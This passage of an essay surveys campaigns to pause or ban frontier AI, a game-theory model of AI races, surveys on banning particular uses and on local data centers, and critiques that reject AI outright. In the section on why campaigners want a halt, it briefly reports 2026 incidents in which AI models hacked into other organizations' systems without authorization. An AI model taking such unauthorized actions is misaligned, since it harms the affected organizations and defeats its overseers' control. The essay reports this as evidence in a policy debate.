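Four campaign groups draw this line differently. PauseAI (2024), which began in the Netherlands, wants a global pause under a treaty. PauseAI US, a separate organization, describes its goal in its *Gov’t Action Kit* (2024) as an indefinite, global pause on frontier AI. Stop AI, founded in California in 2024, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI more intelligent and economically productive than any one person in every field. ControlAI, a nonprofit that works mainly with lawmakers, wants to prohibit superintelligence.

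| Group | What must stop | Until when | What may continue | Accepted tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training of general AI more powerful than GPT-4 | Developers can build it safely and it is under democratic control | Narrow AI and almost all existing systems | Legal, peaceful protest; lobbying; public education |
| PauseAI US | Frontier AI development | There is confidence that it is safe, and representative oversight exists | AI below the frontier, which its demand does not cover | Protests, petitions, lobbying, legal action |
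| Stop AI | General-purpose AI at GPT-4's level or above; all AI-generated text, images, audio and video | Never | Small, specialized tools | Nonviolent civil disobedience, including blockades |
| ControlAI | Superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it | No end date or condition | Specialized AI and other systems it considers benign | Briefing lawmakers, drafting bills, media work, messages from constituents |

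PauseAI's *FAQ* says the group does not want to ban all AI, "only the development of the largest general-purpose AI systems". It adds that many members work in AI development and consider themselves techno-optimists. One version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* reads "Many AI systems are benign. Superintelligent AI is not", and another, for British lawmakers, credits specialized AI with advances in science and medicine. Stop AI is more guarded about whether it wants to ban all AI, answering "Not necessarily, just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive." PauseAI US describes its proposal as "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe", which implies no objection to weaker systems.

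The limits PauseAI proposed in 2024 have become stricter in effect because AI has improved. They cover any model with more than 10¹² parameters (adjustable numbers), any that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and any that its developers expect to surpass GPT-4. The proposal would still exempt an image-recognition program that diagnoses cancer, but it would now stop companies from training replacements for the chatbots most people use, although the existing ones could stay. PauseAI's more recent wording refers to "the most powerful general AI systems" and does not mention GPT-4.

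Under the 2024 proposal, many models would be legal only with a license. An international agency would have to approve training runs above a certain size, such as a billion parameters, which is a thousandth of the size at which the prohibition begins. PauseAI expects that training a dangerous model may one day cost a few thousand dollars, and suggests that governments should then consider restricting the publication of training methods and the improvement of computer chips. Such rules would affect a great deal of computing unrelated to superintelligence.

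Stop AI's proposal would leave much less AI in use. It would have governments destroy every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and eventually lower the cap to 10¹² for all neural networks, the type of program behind most modern AI. An ordinary graphics card performs 10¹² operations in under a second, so the lower cap, taken literally, comes close to a ban on modern AI. It would rule out almost every useful neural network, including those that read medical scans, although Stop AI thinks it would leave room for some innovation in specialized tools. The group may have confused an amount of computation with a speed, because it compares its cap with the 80 teraflops of IBM's Watson computer, which is a number of operations per second.

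### From blockades to bills

All four groups pursue their aims without violence, but only Stop AI breaks the law on purpose. Its members planned to block OpenAI's entrance with a sit-in on October 21, 2024, which an organizer described in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) as a way to be a "thorn in OpenAI's side". The group hopes to get 3.5% of the population, about 12 million people in the United States, to actively join peaceful protests. It takes the figure from research on campaigns to overthrow tyrannical governments, and that research may be a poor guide to stopping an industry.

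Stop AI counts property damage as violence and rejects it, according to *You can’t trust violence*, while PauseAI rejects all illegal activity. Fortune (2026) reported that a Stop AI co-founder disappeared after allegedly assaulting another leader in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. The group says it has removed him. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* condemned the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home as morally wrong. PauseAI also considers attacks on people's character incompatible with nonviolence, and it cited this principle when it broke with PauseAI US in 2026, according to *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

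ControlAI has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries, and by July 2026 more than 125 British lawmakers backed its campaign, as Fortune (2026) reported. The statement they support describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for binding government regulation of the most powerful systems, so a lawmaker could sign it without wanting a ban.

Legislators in both countries have since proposed one. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British parliament. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such private members' bills very rarely become law. In the United States, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had safety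 rules in place. Its penalties include up to 20 years in prison and the forced dissolution of companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several employees of AI companies endorsed it. One of them, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong".

The American bill shows how hard it is to separate the most powerful systems from the rest in law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Models already match professionals in mathematics, programming and parts of physics. If a court read "a broad range" loosely, the permanent ban could cover systems that Sanders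 and Casar apparently meant only to pause.

### Why campaigners want a halt instead of safeguards

Nobody has demonstrated a way to control an AI system far more capable than the people overseeing it. ControlAI says no such method exists, and PauseAI thinks alignment will very likely remain unsolved for at least a decade. Several incidents in 2026 made this worry more concrete. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face also got into four other services, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems, and a Meta model hacked another company, as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. Better test arrangements might have prevented some of this, but the developers still failed to contain models much weaker than a superintelligence.

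Stop AI goes further and argues that no experiment could ever prove that an AGI will never want something that leads to human extinction. This is true, but no experiment can prove that anything will stay safe forever. People accept bridges and vaccines anyway because the risk is small and the harm limited. Demanding certainty makes sense only if any remaining chance of extinction is too high. Stop AI would also staff the government's AI agency only with people who believe the control problem is impossible to solve, so the officials would be unlikely to recognize a solution. PauseAI leaves open whether the problem can be solved, and would never allow the training of such systems if it can't.

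Like advocates of a general slowdown, these campaigners argue that AI could do permanent harm, and they consider the risk far too high to take. PauseAI compares the situation to boarding a plane whose engineers see a 14% chance of a crash. It gives 14% as AI researchers' average estimate of the chance of very bad outcomes. The median is only 5%, so a minority with very high estimates pulls up the average, though few people would board at 5% either. But the comparison leaves out what passengers would lose by staying on the ground, and someone flying to a hospital for a life-saving operation might take the risk.

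A halt might also stop useful safety research. Some researchers want to keep training stronger models up to the limit of what they can confidently control, then use those models to work on alignment. Advocates of a halt reply that an AI able to solve the hard parts of alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. Neither side can prove its case without building such an AI. This objection to a halt has weakened since 2023, because current models give researchers plenty to study. But PauseAI's requirement that developers guarantee safety before they train a more powerful model could be circular, because some safety methods may need testing on a model that powerful.

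Campaigners want a treaty because a company or country that stops alone may only fall behind. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, argues that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. It also warns that racing ahead of China might leave American companies only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. PauseAI thinks that China would sign if the treaty reliably stopped other countries too, and that the Chinese government has particular reason to fear technology it can't control.

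A treaty would need inspectors who could detect secret training. PauseAI proposes tracking chips, monitoring electricity use, inspecting data centers and rewarding whistleblowers. It argues that this is feasible because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. That concentration will help enforcement less as developers find ways to train capable models with less computing power. Stop AI concedes that a fixed limit on computing power will become obsolete.

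### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

After the 2025 statement, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes this warning and questions its assumption that a state always does best by racing. The paper presents the Leuven model, which has two rival countries and simple payoffs.

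Each state chooses to race or to pause. A state that wins safely, by being first to build a superintelligence it can control, gets a payoff of 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. At *W* = 1 the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states get −*C*, the cost of losing control. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing this catastrophe, and a state that pauses and wins has none. A state's expected payoff is therefore

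*p*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *p*)[*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*],

where *p* is its chance of winning, *s* is the probability that its own superintelligence would be safe, and *r* is the same probability for its rival's. Both *s* and *r* equal 0.85 for a state that races and 1 for a state that pauses.

Racing improves a state's chance of winning. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is uncertainty about the technology. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by *e*^(0.15/σ). For two equal states and σ = 0.1, racing alone raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. With *W* = 1, the model then gives each state these expected payoffs:

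| Choices | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| This state pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

At *C* = 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.28, although they would each have got 0.50 if both had paused. This is the situation that critics of a moratorium have in mind. At *C* = 5, each state does best by copying the other, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. At *C* = 10, a state does slightly better by pausing even if its rival races.

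The changes happen at exact thresholds. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let *B* = 0.15/σ. A state gains from joining a rival's pause if

*C* > *W*(1 − *e*^(−*B*))*q*/0.15 − 1,

and from pausing while its rival races if

*C* > 0.85*W*(*e*^*B* − 1)*q*/0.15 − 1.

For the equal states in the table, the results are about 1.6 and 8.9. At *C* = 1.6, losing control is 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, with a safe defeat counted as zero. Any government that believed the 15% figure and took extinction seriously would probably put *C* well above 1.6. It should then want a mutual pause, though it might still race if it did not trust its rival.

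Trust matters less when the states know less about the technology. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

A leader with a 95% chance of winning does best to pause at any positive *C*, since it will probably win anyway and has no reason to risk disaster, but the laggard still races unless *C* exceeds about 3.9.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging. They point to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and to the safety institutes that several governments set up afterward. But signing a declaration requires very little of a government, and President Trump's opposition to a slowdown suggests that this concern can weaken when a government changes.

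The result depends on several simplifications. The states choose once, at the same time, and the race ends when one of them wins. Roussel and colleagues expect a third competitor to make a moratorium harder to sustain. They treat each state as a single rational actor, although a president facing an election may care more about the next two years than about the country's long-term interest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the moratorium, but readers can check the equations.

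The 15% risk figure also determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it gains. If the risk were 5%, equal states would need a *C* of about 2.9 before either joined a pause. Roussel and colleagues base their figure on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, so it reflects expert opinion rather than measurement.

The model leaves out the problem of verification, which a treaty would have to solve. Between the two thresholds, each state needs to know that the other has really stopped. The model also assumes that the pause ends with one of the two states building a superintelligence that is certain to be safe, and the payoff of 0.50 for pausing comes entirely from the chance of being that state. This assumption fits the 2025 statement, under which the prohibition could end once scientists and the public were satisfied,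 but not Stop AI's permanent ban, under which no state would ever receive that payoff.

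## Opposing particular uses of AI and local data centers

A halt to frontier AI would not satisfy everyone who wants some uses of AI banned. An app that turns a classmate's photograph into a fake nude does not need a frontier model, and a program that recommends prison sentences can be quite simple. People who oppose uses like these care less about how capable a system is than about what someone does with it, and to whom. They can consistently welcome AI in one setting and want it outlawed in another, just as someone can approve of security cameras in a bank but object to them in a changing room.

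### Why people want some uses forbidden

Some decisions seem to need a person who can answer for them. A defendant can ask a judge for reasons and appeal against the sentence, and a judge who takes bribes can lose the job. A computer program can't be punished in this way, and when it makes a mistake, the court and the developer may blame each other. Defenders of AI in courts can reply that human judges are inconsistent too, and that a law could make the court liable. Many objectors would probably accept an AI that only advised a human judge, provided the judge did more than sign off on its recommendations. That condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because research cited in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a study of opinion on military AI, suggests that people who merely monitor an automated system lose track of what it is doing and find it harder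 to step in.

Other uses work only because they mislead someone. A dating profile that AI has made more attractive helps its owner but harms whoever believes it. Disclosing the use of AI would resolve the objection in many such cases, though it would also remove most of the benefit. Disclosure does not protect the victim of a fake nude picture, who can be humiliated even if everyone knows it is fake.

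The objection that AI replaces something that should be human is the hardest to satisfy. Someone who thinks a baby needs a person to hold it will not change their mind when a childcare robot passes its safety tests. Critics of this objection can answer that many people once called in vitro fertilization unnatural and later accepted it, and that a lonely person who turns to a chatbot may have no human company to lose. An objector can grant both points and still think society should offer lonely people human company instead of a chatbot.

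### A study of 100 uses

Such reasons predict public judgments well. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 applications, half personal and half organizational. Twenty concerned how people treat AI, such as being rude to a voice assistant. The sample matched the US population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant rated 12 randomly drawn applications, so about 70 people rated each one. For each application, participants first ticked which of five qualities applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated its acceptability from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

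The averages ranged from 1.31, for letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear bombs, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant. The table shows four applications, with the share of participants who ticked each quality.

| Application | Acceptability | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI determines criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 39% | 50% | 62% |
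| Romantic relationship with an AI robot | 1.89 | 42% | 11% | 26% | 97% | 12% |
| AI makes a dating profile more attractive | 3.23 | 19% | 48% | 84% | 35% | 35% |
| AI creates employee work schedules | 5.70 | 13% | 83% | 5% | 15% | 37% |

Participants rejected AI sentencing and robot romance almost equally, but for different reasons. Nearly everyone called AI sentencing risky, and most thought it reduced accountability. Fewer than half called the romance risky, but 97% called it unnatural. A safer robot would therefore do little to make the romance acceptable, whereas human review might well make some role for AI in sentencing acceptable.

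Eriksson and colleagues used regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best predict one quantity from several others. For the 40 applications in which an organization puts AI to work, the result was

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64*R* + 1.05*B* − 2.27*D* − 2.62*U* − 0.99*A*,

where *R*, *B*, *D*, *U* and *A* are the shares of participants who ticked risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. For AI sentencing this gives 5.92 − 1.49 + 0.21 − 0.89 − 1.31 − 0.61 = 1.83, very close to the actual 1.85. Reduced accountability costs sentencing only 0.61 points, less than half as much as risk or unnaturalness, so the argument about accountable judges seems to explain only part of the public's dislike. In personal applications, accountability has almost no weight and benefit has a great deal (2.72).

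To test the approach, the researchers predicted the average acceptability rating of each of the 100 applications using a formula fitted to the other 99. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variance in these ratings, compared with 69.6% when the formula used only risk and benefit. A company that proves its product safe and useful may therefore still face other objections.

The 91.4% figure describes average ratings, and individuals disagree much more. Differences among applications accounted for only 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings. Participants also ticked the qualities just before they rated acceptability, and a person who already dislikes an application may call it risky or dishonest for that reason. Eriksson and colleagues tried to remove this effect by averaging the perceptions of people who accepted an application with those of people who rejected it. The five qualities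 then predicted 46.6% of the variance, which is still substantial, but the 91.4% figure probably overstates how well anyone could forecast the reception of a new product.

People with more experience of AI found it somewhat more acceptable (a correlation of 0.22). This might mean that some objections fade with use, or that people who object avoid using AI. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

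### A right to deal with a human

A person who objects to a machine's decision may want only the option of having a human decide instead. This is a milder demand than a ban because it leaves the AI in place for everyone else. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has included a limited right of this kind since 2018. With some exceptions, people can refuse decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them.

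The ratings in the 100-application study are consistent with a right limited in that way. Participants accepted customer service without human involvement (5.12), even though many people complain about it. They were less accepting of AI that issues traffic tickets (3.70) or determines eligibility for government benefits (3.59), and they rejected AI that hires people without human review (2.73), judges small claims (2.64) or decides asylum cases (2.42). The more a decision can change someone's life, the more people seem to want a human to make it. These ratings are only indirect evidence of support for a right, because a person can accept a company's use of a chatbot and still want a way to reach an employee.

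Attitudes toward AI in care are similar. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of 1,082 American adult citizens, 66% said they would be uncomfortable with an AI therapist on a smartphone in place of an in-person visit, and 24% said they would be comfortable. The question was about respondents' own care, not whether others should be free to choose the app.

### What Americans would not allow

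The same survey did ask about prohibition. YouGov gave each respondent 10 items from a list of 15 and asked whether publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do them. Large majorities would forbid the following:

- sexually explicit content of children (92%), or images of children "undressed" to underwear or swimwear (90%)
- sexually explicit content of real adults without their consent (88%)
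- instructions for making illegal drugs, and instructions for or encouragement of self-harm (86% each)
- hate speech against protected groups (85%)
- identifying private individuals in images without their consent (77%)
- instructions for making weapons, and "undressed" images of real adults (76% each)
- recommending how people should vote (73%)

Opinion was more divided on whether AI should be allowed to give definitive medical diagnoses or treatment plans (59% against), medical information without a diagnosis (54%) and personalized legal advice (45%). Only 34% would forbid it from giving investment advice.

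Much of this list reveals little about attitudes to AI. Nearly everyone who objects to AI-generated sexual images of children would object just as much if a person drew or edited them by hand. Advice on voting is different, because newspapers and neighbors give it freely. The 73% who would forbid it must object either to AI giving it or to the influence a few companies could gain over elections. Comparing each use with the same act by a human is a simple way to tell whether people object to AI itself. Eriksson and colleagues used a similar test to choose their applications, dropping those that would raise the same moral concern without AI.

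Attitudes toward different uses of AI can vary sharply within one industry. In the YouGov survey, 71% found it unacceptable for filmmakers to replace all actors with AI-generated characters, but only 22% objected to AI translation for subtitles. Translators also lose work to AI, so concern for jobs can't easily explain the gap. Viewers may care more about seeing a human actor than about who wrote the subtitles.

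The European Union has banned one of the uses of AI that Americans reject most strongly, "nudification" apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission. Legislators added it to the EU's AI Act through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Opponents of a particular use can therefore win a ban without slowing AI as a whole.

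### Military AI and the machine that kills unaided

Campaigners against autonomous weapons apply the accountability argument to decisions to kill, which they hold a machine must never make, however accurate it is. Jungherr and colleagues studied how far this principle extends to other military uses of AI. Early in 2026, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for them, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six scenarios were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three of the scenarios involved lethal force, and the degree of human control varied. The averages for three of the nine publics illustrate the results.

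| What the AI does | United States | United Kingdom | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzes satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.40 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.33 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.99 | 4.71 | 5.36 |
| Identifies potential targets for future air strikes | 4.85 | 4.67 | 5.38 |
| Suggests attack options during combat | 4.83 | 4.45 | 5.28 |
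| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 | 3.89 | 5.06 |

The last scenario had the least support in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that people are uneasy mainly about lethal force without human oversight and do not reject military AI as such.

The researchers also measured principled opposition by asking whether respondents agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. This opposition had almost no association with support for the six uses overall (a standardized coefficient of −0.02, where 0 means no association). For the fully autonomous weapon alone, the coefficient was −0.17. In both cases, respondents'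 general view of AI's benefits predicted support more strongly. The researchers had not planned the separate analysis of the autonomous weapon, so it is somewhat weaker evidence, but it fits the low ratings for that scenario.

Principled opposition also seems to weaken when people consider a concrete case. American respondents gave an average of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control, but they gave 4.31 to a defense system that does this when it destroys enemy units on a battlefield. Some respondents may have pictured it shooting at tanks that were about to attack. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, Americans gave only 1.34 to letting an AI make decisions about launching conventional bombs or missiles. The two surveys differ in several ways, including their samples and their wording ("acceptable" in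 one, "appropriate" in the other), but a gap of about three points on a seven-point scale suggests that answers depend heavily on whether people imagine defense or attack.

### Do opponents of data centers oppose AI?

People who oppose a local data center may object to AI, to higher electricity bills or to a large building near home, and each objection could end for a different reason.

Opposition to local data centers grew quickly in 2026. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reported a January Politico poll of 2,093 American adults, in which 37% would support a new data center within three miles of their home, 28% would oppose it and 36% would do neither. In February and March, 49% opposed new data centers in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*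 (2026). TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reported that by August, opposition had reached 75% in a poll for Heatmap Pro, and more than 530 counties and municipalities had restricted or banned construction. The most recent figure, from Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* in late November, is lower, at 57%.

Poll results vary partly because the answer options differ. In March, Gallup found that about seven in ten Americans opposed AI data centers in their area, and that 48% of Americans were strongly opposed (Jones (2026), *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Annenberg found 49% opposed in total that month. Almost all of Gallup's respondents took a side, while nearly a third of Annenberg's were neutral. The increase in opposition is still real, because pollsters who repeated their own questions also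 found it.

Cost is the most obvious explanation. Data centers now use about 4.4% of the country's electricity, up from 1.9% in 2018 (Fortune, 2026). In the Politico poll, support for a local data center fell from 37% to 23% if it would add $5 to the respondent's monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50 (Draeger, 2026, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*). The first $5 reduced support more than the next $45 did, so many people may object to paying anything for a technology company's building. Respondents also named higher electricity costs (29%) and blackouts (24%) as their main concern more often than job losses (21%). Mike Greenfield, whose firm conducts the Heatmap polls, thinks the growing opposition is "mostly about energy costs" (quoted in Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*).

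The question about bills shows how supporters react to the prospect of paying more. It can't explain why 28% were opposed before the pollster mentioned higher bills, although some of them may have assumed that their bills would rise. That assumption isn't necessarily right. Plautz and Marshall cite a consultancy report that found data centers had no effect on electricity prices nationally but were linked to higher prices on the grid that serves parts of the Midwest and the Mid-Atlantic.

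A survey designed by Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere suggests that opposition to local data centers is more about the buildings than about AI. In November 2025, 1,000 Americans rated four kinds of local project from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, better than petrochemical plants (0.37) but worse than car factories (0.57) and e-commerce warehouses (0.61). *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports that expected effects on the community's quality of life were nearly three times as important as any other factor, including electricity prices. Ansolabehere concludes that people judge data centers the way they judge other big industrial projects. But "quality of life" is so broad that people who dislike a project for any reason, including AI, may predict that it will make life worse.

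Researchers at the University of Virginia reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. People weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities, but their opinions of data centers were judgments of the AI industry as a whole, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026). The institute wants more data centers for national security reasons, but that gives it no obvious reason to prefer this explanation. Both studies may be right about the time when they were conducted, because the Virginia research began in June 2026, after months of protests and publicity that could have led people to associate data centers with AI.

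Other evidence on this connection is mixed. Half of the respondents in the January Politico poll supported building more data centers in the United States. When the question described a push by President Trump to develop AI by building them, support fell from 49% to 28% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024. The new wording added both Trump and AI, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to each. The best evidence that growing dislike of AI did not cause the rise in opposition comes from Annenberg's follow-up survey, which found that opposition to local data centers had risen 12 points, to 61%, while broader views of AI had stayed stable (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*). However, people who already disliked AI may have begun to apply that view to data centers.

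Americans' opinions of data centers became more negative between January and the summer. The share who thought data centers were mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life rose from 30% to 49%, and the share who thought they were bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%, according to a Pew survey of 10,548 adults reported in Help Net Security's *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative* (2026).

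In a May poll of 6,872 registered voters by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) takes this as a sign that opposition to data centers reflects wider anger about AI. This is weak evidence without the same figure for supporters, since most Americans may not know of a data center nearby either. The same poll offers stronger evidence: 49% supported a moratorium on building new data centers, while 34% opposed one near their home. At least 15% of voters therefore supported a moratorium without opposing a data center near their own home. Their objection is more likely to concern the pace or terms of the expansion than its effects on their own neighborhood.

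ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) reports a July survey in which Morning Consult asked 2,202 registered voters about a data center that had to disclose its electricity use, pay the full cost of the electrical infrastructure it needed and go through a public review. Under those conditions, 58% would allow the project, 24% would still stop it and 18% were unsure. ARI is an advocacy group that campaigns for such conditions, and the question gave no arguments against the project. Even so, the result suggests that many opponents want better terms, and that only a minority of voters would reject a data center on any terms. The 24% is also not a minimum estimate of opposition to AI as such, because those voters may have been thinking of noise, water or farmland, which the conditions did not cover.

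## Rejecting AI as such

Someone who rejects AI as such would oppose a data center even if it were silent, used little water and paid for all its own electricity. Some people reject AI because they think it reproduces discrimination and authoritarian government by its nature. Others oppose all industrial technology, or believe that making, judging and caring should remain human work. These views can overlap, but they lead to different demands, and not everyone who holds one wants AI prohibited.

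### AI as a political technology

Dan McQuillan, a computing lecturer at Goldsmiths, University of London, has called himself an "AI abolitionist". In *Resisting AI* (2022), he uses "AI" to mean the software together with the institutions that run it and the ideas that justify it, so removing bias from the software would leave most of what he objects to in place.

McQuillan's argument begins with how deep-learning models work. They find statistical patterns in old data, and nobody can say exactly why a model flagged one person as a risk and not another. When a welfare office uses such a model, past discrimination affects who gets money, and officials deal less directly with the people they judge. He calls this "supercharged bureaucracy". Governments that want to spend less have a reason to adopt it, because it can ration benefits on a large scale. In a crisis, a government could use the same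 methods to find people to exclude.

McQuillan argues that AI makes authoritarian answers to social problems easier to adopt, though he denies that it is fascist or must lead to fascism. Reboot's *Resisting AI ft. Dan McQuillan* quotes his claim that AI is partisan through its "inherent reinforcement of rigid dualisms", and not only because powerful people use it. In *Generative AI Isn’t Your Friend*, the anarchist writer ziq (2026) responds to those who say that AI is just a tool and capitalism is the problem by asking, "A tool for whom though?", and argues that investors develop the technologies that suit them.

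If the harm comes from the whole arrangement, regulating it piece by piece won't help much. McQuillan thinks that ethical principles, laws, technical fixes and human supervisors have done little to limit the harm. Ludd (2026), in *Stop talking about AI, start talking about techno-fascism*, makes a similar complaint about AI's opponents. After attending a London march where speakers covered everything from surveillance to existential risk, Ludd concluded that people who see AI as a neutral technology end up with a "laundry list of issues" for regulators.

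McQuillan's most concrete example is DOGE, the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk in the second Trump administration. *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover* describes how DOGE set out to review 76,000 contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs within 30 days. The office used an ordinary language model and instructed it to mark contracts for diversity programs as "munchable", meaning fit for cancellation. A proper review would have required knowledge of medical care and of how the department's services depend on one another.

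The example supports a narrower conclusion than McQuillan's. People at DOGE decided to cancel diversity programs and wrote that decision into the instructions. A different government could have told the same model to look for overpriced contracts. But AI let a few people review about 2,500 contracts a day, which by hand would have taken many officials, some of whom might have objected. That is a good reason to fear AI in the hands of any government. A law that made officials justify each cancellation would partly address that fear.

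McQuillan's case for rejection therefore depends heavily on his claim that regulation can't work. The European Union has given people a limited right to refuse automated decisions and has banned nudification apps, so some regulation is possible. He could reply that such laws don't address the larger change in how governments work. In the magazine Logic, he cited the British government's 2017 plan to transform itself through automation and AI, and argued that such changes alter public services without any democratic debate.

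In 2022 McQuillan still hoped for a transformed kind of AI that would serve the common good. By 2025 he was promoting "decomputing", which means shrinking AI's infrastructure and taking decisions back from automated systems. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Is an Anti-Fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Possible?*, he called for closing the largest AI data centers and turning their sites into common land. He wants councils of workers and residents, perhaps based on union branches or parent-teacher associations, to organize the refusal of AI. The councils would ask how any technology affects relations between people and how it interacts with living things.

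Those questions might not always lead to refusal. A council of disabled people could apply them to a small speech-recognition program and approve it. A review of the book, also titled *Resisting AI*, contrasts McQuillan's view with a short story by Cadwell Turnbull in which the users of an AI on the island of St. Thomas govern it democratically and can vote to change its settings. If real institutions could govern AI this way, much of McQuillan's objection would apply to the people who control AI and not to AI itself. His more recent *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (2026) treats AI as a symptom of deeper changes in the existing order, which raises the question of how much good abolishing AI alone would do.

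### AI as part of a technological system

Neo-Luddites take their name from the English workers who broke textile machines in the 1810s, but they object to much more than machines that replace workers. In 1990 the American writer Chellis Glendinning proposed dismantling nuclear, chemical, electromagnetic and genetic engineering technologies. People with these views see AI as the latest of many technologies they reject.

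Much of the theory comes from the French philosopher Jacques Ellul. The book chapter *The Technological System* explains that his central concept, technique, covers all the methods people use to achieve maximum efficiency, including machines, office procedures and habits of mind. Ellul thought the demand for efficiency tends to override every other human concern.

People may also end up with technology that they never wanted. Some people adopt a tool for its immediate advantage, and others must then follow or fall behind. Polak, in *Technology is becoming a cohesive organism*, compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off, and observes that even the Amish have made compromises with technology against their wishes. Casse-rôles' *Balance ton smartphone* (2025), a French text, mentions train tickets that cost less when bought on a smartphone.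 People without a smartphone therefore pay more, although nobody is required to own one.

Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people and injured 23 in a bombing campaign against modern technology, turned this idea into an argument against reform. In *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (2011), he argued that competition favors systems that pursue short-term advantage with little regard for the long term over those that hold back for the sake of the future. By "systems" he meant anything that tends to maintain and spread itself, such as a company or a state.

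Anti-Tech Resistance, a group that began in Rennes, France, in 2022, draws heavily on Kaczynski's writings. It wants to destroy the technological system and return to pre-industrial technology. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that the group now calls itself Anti-Tech Revolution and, unlike Kaczynski, seeks to dismantle the system by legal and nonviolent means.

In November 2024 its members forced the cancellation of a talk at a cybersecurity and defense conference in Rennes. Their press release, Anti-Tech Resistance's *European Cyber Week* (2024), gives five reasons to oppose AI:

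- American companies own much of the infrastructure, so AI will not make France more sovereign.
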